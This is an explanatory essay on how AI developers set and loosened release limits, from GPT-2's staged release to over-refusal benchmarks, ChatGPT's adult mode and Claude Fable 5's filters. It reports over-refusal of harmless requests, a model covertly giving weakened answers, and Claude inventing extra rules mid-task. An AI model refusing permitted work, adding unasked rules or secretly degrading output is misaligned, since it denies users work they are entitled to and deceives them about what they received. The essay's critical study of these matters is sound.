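OpenAI called its decision to withhold the larger versions of GPT-2 an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to give them time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but did not promise to release the larger versions. It announced a staged release only in May, three months after the limit began. Because OpenAI had not said at the start that it expected to loosen the limit, GPT-2 is a weaker example of a planned strict start than the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA.

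OpenAI limited the release of GPT-2 by model size, because larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably. It could study how people used one size before publishing the next, but could not take back a version people had already downloaded. The dates and sizes below come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI's early announcements gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions.

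| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and the updated report |

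### What OpenAI examined between stages

In May 2019, OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions of GPT-2 with outside partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how easily software could detect the model's output.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the credibility studies for Cornell. In an early study, a person picked the better GPT-2 articles, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In one group of readers, 72% judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement.

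In a later study, people did not select the stories. Software removed advertisements and other stray text from 300 stories per model, and 200 people per model each rated one story for clarity, accuracy and believability. The average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. One reader complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but no reader said they thought a machine had written the text.

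The difference in credibility between the two largest versions of GPT-2 was small enough to be chance, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives this as a reason for publishing the largest. A weakness of this reasoning is that it compares the new version only with the one already public. A developer who judges each step that way can approve several small increases that would have looked large together. For GPT-2, most of the rise in credibility had come at the previous step.

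OpenAI also built a program that detected text from the largest version about 95% of the time. Like a filter for rare harmful requests, a detector for rare machine-written posts can be wrong about most of what it flags. If a language model wrote 1% of a website's posts, and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds of post, 84% of its flags would be mistakes. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, about 9% of the flags would be mistakes. Larger versions were also harder to detect. The simple detector that OpenAI published in May was 88% accurate on the smallest version and 74% on the largest.

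The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies and found that it quickly learned to reproduce the vocabulary and positions of each. The results were uneven. One passage from the right-wing version argued against Christianity for several lines before returning to its usual targets. The study showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda, but it did not show that extremists wanted to use it or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

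OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring public forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment before. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code and no campaign. The talk had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about the technology. This is fairly good evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, who do not plan in public, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. It is also weak evidence about the largest version, which the people on those forums did not yet have.

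### Publicity, secrecy and exaggerated danger

Many academic researchers thought the February announcement was a publicity stunt. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* describes how OpenAI briefed selected journalists under an embargo, which led to many alarming stories on the same day. The article suggests "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator" as an accurate headline. In a post that Zeus News reproduces, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton mocked the "puffy press release" and wrote that the world had "promptly lost its mind".

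OpenAI could reasonably answer that it had never claimed the danger was certain. But the danger was hard to check because outsiders could not test the model. *The Gradient*, an online magazine about AI, published an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. It then published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which disputed the assumption that access to AI is always good.

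The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He tried to make the best case for release, though he was not sure it was right. He rejected the complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special. Although it contained no new algorithm, it had shown the public what such models could do.

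He then estimated how much protection the delay would provide. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken eight processors a month to train. Renting 80 processors for a month would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that. So the delay would give people at least a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed. After that, it would mainly exclude those who could not spend $100,000. A government that wanted to disrupt an election could easily pay that much, but many of the people trying to detect its propaganda could not.

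### The copy from Brown University

Howard's estimate was close. In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model for anyone to download. They had no previous experience with language models and adapted code from Grover, a similar model that another research group had built. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model came close to GPT-2 on most standard tests.

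Their account also supports the complaint about reproducible research. OpenAI had published few details of how it cleaned its training data, so the students had to guess at its filtering rules. They tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with questions but did not succeed.

OpenAI's example influenced others for a while. The developers of Grover, Hugging Face and AI21 Labs held back some of their larger models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a copy of GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. His *Addendum* reported that the copy performed much worse than the original, so withholding it made little difference. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them released the full-size model for six months. The delay was voluntary, like the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, which lasted because every scientist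 observed it. The GPT-2 delay lost most of its effect as soon as one group stopped observing it.

OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 on November 5, as Synced (2019) reported that day. It conceded that other groups had released larger models since August. The last ten weeks or so of delay therefore gave very little protection, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

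*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still lists staged release among recommended methods, but warns about leaks. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the parameters, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the launch.

### GPT-3 behind a waiting list

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI issued no public warning like the one in 2019. Gwern, in *Scaling hypothesis*, recalls "remarkably little interest from researchers".

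OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's parameters. From June 2020 it let chosen developers and researchers use the model through an API, an interface that passes a customer's text to OpenAI's computers and returns the model's answer. Others could join a waiting list. OpenAI reviewed what customers planned to build, and limited how much text they could generate and how fast. If a customer misused the model, OpenAI could cut off access, which it could not do with GPT-2.

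OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), it said it had done so because it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. It did not claim that GPT-3 was harmless. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to open the service, since it sold access to GPT-3. It did not publish figures that would let outsiders check how much misuse it missed.

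By then OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected to be common. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and users who role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had designed its guidelines and detection to look for political content, so it is unlikely that it found these other uses only because it was looking for them. But a skilled disinformation campaign would try hard to stay hidden, so the finding shows that OpenAI's fears were incomplete, not that they were mistaken.

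OpenAI originally capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier influence campaigns had relied on people writing long articles. When it let a small number of customers generate longer text, it found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke its rules, something it had not learned in nine months of studying GPT-2. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk. The cap had also restricted every customer who wanted long text for a legitimate purpose.

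### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its present approach iterative deployment. It releases gradually more capable systems, watches how people use each one, and applies what it learns to the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because releasing systems this way lets society adapt in small steps and exposes threats that laboratory research would miss.

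Unlike starting strict, iterative deployment does not require a tight limit at the beginning. It can justify an earlier release if a developer learns mainly from use, because holding a system back also delays the lessons. Gans's model similarly supports earlier release of technologies that people can withdraw. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that a developer can responsibly move much faster when it keeps control of the model.

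The approach also assumes that each system resembles the last. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, said in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that it works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always meet that condition. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that gradual release can expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has dealt with them. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release. It says it might test those models in secure settings or limit them to trusted users, as it later did with its strongest cybersecurity capabilities.

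### The dispute over what GPT-2 proved

In the 2025 document, OpenAI also reinterpreted the GPT-2 episode. It wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at all mental work, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, all a developer could do was practise for the leap by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said this was why it initially withheld GPT-2. It now expects steady progress, in which each system provides lessons for the next.

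Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had helped plan the release and called this a rewriting of history. He wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 documents mostly support him. The February announcement lists spam, fake news and impersonation, and does not mention a leap to AGI. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the technology might be good enough for disinformation in "one or two years". The May update defined staged release as a way to assess the effects after each step.

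OpenAI's later account also has some support. In February 2019 it described the decision as possibly an early case of safety concerns that would grow, and in November it completed the staged release partly as a test case for future developers. This suggests the release was partly preparation for later risks, but it doesn't show that OpenAI expected those risks to grow suddenly rather than slowly.

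The lack of known misuse does not settle whether the caution was excessive. Mowshowitz argues that the fears look silly only in hindsight, since nobody knew in February 2019 what would happen if the full model were released. This argument is stronger for the first few months of delay than for the last ten weeks, when people could already download the copy from Brown.

Brundage was more worried about future decisions than about the history. He thought the document treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and called that attitude very dangerous for advanced AI. Under iterative deployment, the developer also collects most of the evidence and decides whether it is strong enough to stop a release. OpenAI had chosen its GPT-2 partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an academic report, had proposed giving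 part of this power to a neutral board, which would choose who gets early access to a model. Researchers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would exclude them from the next release.

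## Chatbots that refuse harmless requests, and limits that moved both ways

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public a year after ending GPT-3's waiting list. Since then, most people have encountered AI limits when a model they can use refuses to answer a question. Many of the refused questions are harmless, and developers have loosened the limits on those considerably since 2023. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to loosen its limits on emotional and sexual conversations for adults within months, but by September 2026 it had not launched the part covering sexual conversations.

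### How a model learns to refuse too much

In 2023 users complained that Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, would not help them "kill" a process in the programming language Python, which means stopping a running program. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites this complaint as an early instance of over-refusal.

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests paired with refusals. The examples show which answers are right, but not why. Suppose 1,000 of the training requests contain the word "kill", and 990 of them are about hurting someone. A model that refuses whenever the word appears will be right on 99% of them, so the training does little to make it use the rest of the sentence. It will then refuse the programmer too. Developers can reduce the problem by adding pairs of examples that use the same word, one harmful and one harmless.

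*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this kind of mistake with 250 harmless questions that share words with dangerous ones. They include questions that use words with two meanings or figures of speech, and questions about video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. The researchers also wrote 200 harmful questions by slightly changing the harmless ones, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". They read and classified every answer themselves.

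| Model | Harmless questions refused | Harmless questions partly refused | Harmful questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no instructions | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

The instructions in the table are a system prompt, text that the developer puts before every conversation. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions set in harmless contexts, such as how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Meta removed the prompt after Röttger and colleagues and others criticised it. Without it, outright refusals of harmless questions fell by more than half, and the model still refused every harmful question at least in part, so on this small test the prompt had added almost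 no protection.

The researchers concluded that the models were probably reacting to single words, but they could not check this because Meta and Mistral had not published the training data. They also thought some over-refusal was worth accepting, because a model that answers any question set in a novel or a film would give harmful instructions to anyone who asked for them as part of a story.

### Safer models refused more of everything

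Cui and colleagues automated the work so they could test far more questions. They had a model with few safeguards write harmful requests and rewrite each one into harmless requests that still sounded alarming. Three other models then voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, and the researchers added 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

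Researchers ranked 32 models by how often they refused harmful prompts, and again by how often they refused harmless prompts that are hard to tell from harmful ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most developers had therefore made their models safer largely by making them refuse more prompts of both kinds.

Changes between versions of one company's models show the same trade-off. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused 57% of the hard harmless prompts, and the January 2024 version refused only 13%. But the later version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts, so OpenAI seems to have loosened the limit partly by letting the model answer more of them. Google tightened its limits. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 10% of the hard harmless prompts, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused 88% but was also much better at refusing harmful ones.

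The correlation describes what developers had done by 2024 and is not inevitable. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard harmless prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 44%, while Claude models still refused most of the harmful ones. Ordinary users would see far lower rates, because the hard set consists of prompts that at least three leading models had already refused.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Current models rarely make the mistakes that XSTest was designed to find. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. They each refused between one and seven of the 250 XSTest questions (0.4% to 2.8%), compared with 16 for GPT-4 in 2023.

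But the same six models refused between 15% and 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models on its questions or similar ones. Röttger and colleagues warned that a good score on XSTest does not show that a model judges requests well in general.

The causes of refusals also seem to have changed. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something a person could use, such as instructions or computer code, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The models then consistently answered 263 of them, which suggests that alarming topics are no longer the main cause.

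Chatbots now rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o, from 2024, refused 0.44% of them, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%. GPT-4o refused none in English or German, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, so testing only in English can miss refusals in other languages.

Biology research is the large exception. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at 12 harmless biology prompts. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions on rare diseases.

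### Answering as much as is safe

OpenAI made changes in 2025 that reduced its reliance on refusals. In February it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, to discourage them from avoiding sensitive topics. In March it relaxed its rules on images, for instance by letting ChatGPT depict adult public figures unless they opted out. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described the March change as a move from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm.

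After those two changes to its rules, OpenAI changed how it trains models to follow them, starting with GPT-5 in August. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with the earlier training method, using OpenAI's o3 model as an example. When asked for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, o3 answered in full if the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused if the same request was worded more bluntly. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the user's apparent intent, but an attacker can disguise their intent and an innocent person can express theirs badly.

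Safe-completion training is based on grading the model's answer instead. One automated grader scores how well the answer follows the safety rules, from 0 to 1, and another scores how helpful it is. The reward is the two scores multiplied. Suppose a complete set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with safer alternatives scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give the explanation.

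OpenAI changed the rule on illegal activity at the same time. Models had refused anything that resembled advice on wrongdoing. Under the new rule, they withhold information that would make a harmful act materially easier, but they may give a broad overview of topics such as how thieves steal cars. They still refuse if the user states an intention to do harm.

Yuan and colleagues say that the old rule was appropriate for early models such as the original GPT-4, and that newer ones can handle finer distinctions. This matches the pattern of starting strict and loosening as the tool improves. But they gave this explanation after OpenAI made the change, and it doesn't show that the company planned in 2023 to loosen the rule.

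### How well safe completion worked

The researchers compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe answers were also more helpful. Because GPT-5 was also more capable in other ways, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. The version with safe completion was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, and it was slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts.

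Its largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gave one point to a bare refusal and two to a refusal with safety advice. A user who wanted the dangerous information would not have found the responses much more helpful.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules provide a better check. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour and rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI employees designed and ran the whole study. Its main results measure helpfulness, not how often each model refused harmless requests.

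Safe completion doesn't always loosen a limit. In the fireworks example, o3 answered the request in full, but GPT-5 would not give the electrical details in response to the same wording. It suggested safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheet and a circuit diagram without numbers. A licensed technician therefore got less help from GPT-5 than from o3.

### The promise to adult users

OpenAI had restricted sexually explicit material in ChatGPT since launch. It tightened the limits on emotional conversations later, in 2025, amid allegations that ChatGPT had contributed to users' suicides.

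In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax both. He said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, and that the restrictions had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He believed OpenAI had now dealt with the most serious issues. From December, it would also allow erotic conversations for verified adults, a feature that became known as adult mode.

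OpenAI missed the December date. Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* reports that Altman declared a "code red" that month and told staff to concentrate on the basic product until early 2026. In March OpenAI postponed adult mode again. A spokesperson said that other work mattered more to more users, but that the company still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*.

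Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the project on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from all three groups. Android Authority reported that OpenAI confirmed the hold and said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. OpenAI was also dropping consumer projects to concentrate on business customers. Research into harm would be a good reason to wait, but OpenAI had other reasons to stop, and it had promised the feature before doing that research.

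### Guessing who is an adult

Adult mode depended on keeping children out. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced age prediction worldwide. The system uses an account's details and activity to estimate whether its owner is under 18, and ChatGPT limits violent and sexual content for users classified as minors.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, the system wrongly classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, and 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If the error rate applied to all of them, adult mode would have been open to about 12 million minors. Such errors had limited consequences while ChatGPT did not write erotica for adults either, but they would have mattered much more once the mode launched.

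OpenAI could have made the system treat more doubtful cases as minors, but ChatGPT would then have mistaken more adults for teenagers, and some adults were already complaining about this. Asking all those adults for proof of age would mean collecting identity documents or photographs from people who might not want them linked to sexual conversations.

User reports are also a misleading guide to the system's errors. An adult mistaken for a teenager will notice and may complain, but a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has no reason to report it. A developer who adjusts the system in response to complaints will therefore tend to let more minors through. Measuring how often the system mistakes minors for adults requires testing it on people whose ages are known.

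### Many restricted to protect a few

Users who want looser limits object to paternalism, which means restricting people for their own good against their wishes. Adults can legally buy erotic novels, and a written conversation with a program involves no other person. The limits also affect more than erotica. Tom's Guide expected the new mode to allow fuller discussion of sexual health and relationships, and adults may find these subjects easier to raise with a chatbot than with a doctor. If ChatGPT treats everyone who mentions sadness as a possible emergency, it becomes less useful to the many people who only want to talk.

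The strength of this objection depends on how many people looser limits would harm, and how the harm compares with what everyone else loses under strict ones. If looser limits would seriously harm one adult in 1,000, the blocking rule from earlier justifies keeping the limits for everyone only when that harm is more than 999 times as bad as what each of the other 999 loses by keeping them. A suicide could easily meet that condition, but a mild attachment to a chatbot might not.

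OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed the mode. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on it, and one warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". Tech Times' *OpenAI Will Launch a 'Naughty' Version of ChatGPT for Adults Despite Oppositions* (2026) reports that they also expected minors to find ways to access it.

Better age checks would address only the last of these worries. An isolated or suicidal 40-year-old would pass any age check and gain access to the conversations that the advisers feared. To protect such people without restricting every adult, OpenAI would have to recognise signs of distress during the conversation, and it would also miss some cases and wrongly flag others. The paternalism objection is therefore strong against a ban on erotic text for all adults, but weaker against a chatbot that changes its behaviour when a user shows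 signs of crisis.

### Grok and pressure from competitors

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had looser limits and already offered sexual content. In January 2026 it became the centre of a scandal because users were asking it to "digitally undress" people in photographs. Most of the people in the images were women, many of whom had not consented, and researchers found sexualised pictures of people who appeared to be minors. Users could make the request publicly on X, so the practice spread quickly. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that some places banned Grok and that xAI had to change it.

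The Grok scandal is strong evidence against releasing an image tool with few limits and waiting for complaints. The victims had not chosen to use Grok, and removing an image does not undo the humiliation or delete the copies other people have saved. The scandal is weaker evidence about ChatGPT's adult mode, which OpenAI planned as text only, partly to prevent fake sexual images of real people. The paternalism objection does not apply to limits on Grok's images, since those limits protect people other than the user.

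Critics of the AI industry also worry that companies loosen limits to keep up with competitors, not because they have learned it is safe. The history of adult mode gives this some support. When Altman promised erotica by a fixed date, a competitor already offered it. Three months later, OpenAI still could not reliably tell children from adults. A company that sets a release date before its age checks are reliable has a reason to accept whatever error rate they have on that date.

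But OpenAI did not launch, even though Grok remained a competitor. Investors worried about a scandal like xAI's, and OpenAI already faced lawsuits over users' suicides. Commercial pressure can therefore tighten a limit as well as loosen it, and either way the new limit may not match the evidence of harm.

### Stricter limits for teenagers

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the company would try to enrol young users automatically. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted that OpenAI had still not set a launch date for a mode for adults and that the old restrictions on erotic content remained.

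Pressure on OpenAI to tighten its limits grew that autumn. Eight state attorneys general sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. On November 16 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now shows a warning to anyone who tries to generate child sexual abuse material and suspends their account for 24 hours. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, OpenAI also released a classifier that flagged 48% fewer images in early tests but found the same number of abusive ones. The drop in flags therefore came from better sorting, not a looser threshold.

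Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported in October that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, had tested the version for teenagers and found that its safeguards did not work as promised. This also matters for adults, because OpenAI can safely loosen their limits only if it can keep teenagers under stricter ones.

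## Claude Fable 5: broad filters at launch, narrowed within months

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. It said it might lower them later but set no date, unlike OpenAI with its adult mode. Perrigo describes the tests behind the decision in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic measured how much the model, without its safeguards, could help a novice trying to make a biological weapon. Biosecurity experts graded the results, and Opus 4 helped significantly more than Google search or earlier Claude models.

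Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not rule out that the model was dangerous, so it chose the stricter of two levels in its voluntary safety policy. Even at that level, the filters were narrow. Kaplan said they targeted the worst weapons, such as those that could start a pandemic, and were not meant to stop every misuse that might kill people. Anthropic could return to the previous level if further testing showed that the model did not need the stricter one.

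Anthropic appears never to have lowered the safeguards on Opus 4. Doing so would have required evidence that the model could not give a novice serious help, which is hard to produce. A company also has little reason to finish testing a model that its customers will soon leave for a newer one. When Anthropic released Fable 5, about a year after Opus 4, it said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of weapons questions was enough.

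### The filters at launch

Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and less capable model, answered instead.

Anthropic said it widened the biology filter because it now worried about well-resourced groups as well as novices, and because its models had become better at real scientific problems. In one test, several models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The models in Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same skill.

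A filter cannot easily separate the two uses by topic. Anthropic points out that researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published the four categories that it wanted the classifier to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
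| High-risk dual use | Authorised attempts to break into a system, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, asking about past vulnerabilities | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

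The safety margin covered much of the third category and some of the fourth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made it "much larger than in any prior launch". A wide margin also reduces the damage from a jailbreak, because a user who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material that is probably harmless.

Anthropic accepted so many wrong blocks because a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In the month before launch, it had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Accepting the wrong blocks spared most users a delay but put most of the burden on biologists and security professionals. Anthropic also had commercial reasons not to wait. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, it had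 confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier.

### "What is protein?"

The day after launch, a writer for an AI newsletter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched him to the weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the same question soon got a normal answer. Either Anthropic was already adjusting the filter, or the filter was inconsistent.

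Over-blocking became a running joke. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* quotes one observer who said in August that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and stopped their sessions mid-task. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month before the launch, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

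The margin also affected people who work with code. Until September, Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests to review a program for vulnerabilities, including ones that other tools could find. Anthropic meant to allow requests for information about past vulnerabilities, but these could still trigger the filter by mistake.

Anthropic said that fallbacks affected fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That figure is an upper limit on such mistakes, because it includes correct fallbacks too, as The Hacker News (2026) noted. It is a poor measure of how much work people lost, because a block halfway through a long programming task and a block on a one-line question each count as one affected session. The figure also predates July, when Anthropic made the cybersecurity filter stricter.

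To learn from these mistakes, Anthropic needed to see what people were asking, so it required business customers to let it keep all their Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. It said it would use the data to detect new attacks and reduce false positives. Some customers objected to the loss of privacy. In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use the model without retention while it built a system to store the data on customers' own infrastructure.

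### Worse answers without notice

The loudest protest at launch was about a limit that Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which it reports its safety tests.

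Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) says the aim was to stop competitors from using Fable 5 to develop rival systems, which the terms of service already prohibited. Hiding such a limit helps the company because a visible block shows a determined rival which wording fails, so the rival can try another.

But users had a different objection to secrecy than to strictness. A biologist who sees a notice knows she did not get the better answer, and can rephrase the question, use another model or complain. A machine-learning researcher who gets secretly weakened code may run it, see a poor result and wrongly conclude that his idea does not work. Academics who tested Fable 5 on such tasks would also have unknowingly published scores that understated its ability.

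Anthropic's secrecy also harmed users whose answers it hadn't weakened. A rate of 0.03% is 300 requests in a million, but nobody who asked about AI development could tell whether theirs was one of them. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Someone could support strict limits on AI development and still agree with him, which helps explain why AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined the protest.

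Late on June 10, the day after launch, Anthropic announced that the system would openly pass these requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

A notice did not resolve another complaint, about who benefits from the limit. Jeremy Howard, who had argued for releasing GPT-2, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase its power over the field. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that such limits would also hold back people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

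By November Anthropic had adopted a more open version of the same policy. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Anthropic trained the next version, Fable 5.2, it limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Anthropic disclosed this when it released the model. Unlike a filter, which can be switched off for trusted customers, a limit built into training presumably applies to everyone who uses the model.

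The secrecy also had a lasting effect on users' trust. In November users again accused Claude of sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus, who handles Anthropic's communication with users, denied that the company had trained it to do so and blamed part of the problem on excessive caution. He said Claude can make up extra rules for itself during a long task and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had found this in Fable 5, in another model, Opus 5.5, and in its own internal work, and it advised users to ask Claude to drop rules it no longer needed. The explanation is plausible, but users could not check it, and the company had given them a reason in June to doubt such assurances.

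### The export order and a stricter filter

On June 12, three days after launch, the US government barred foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

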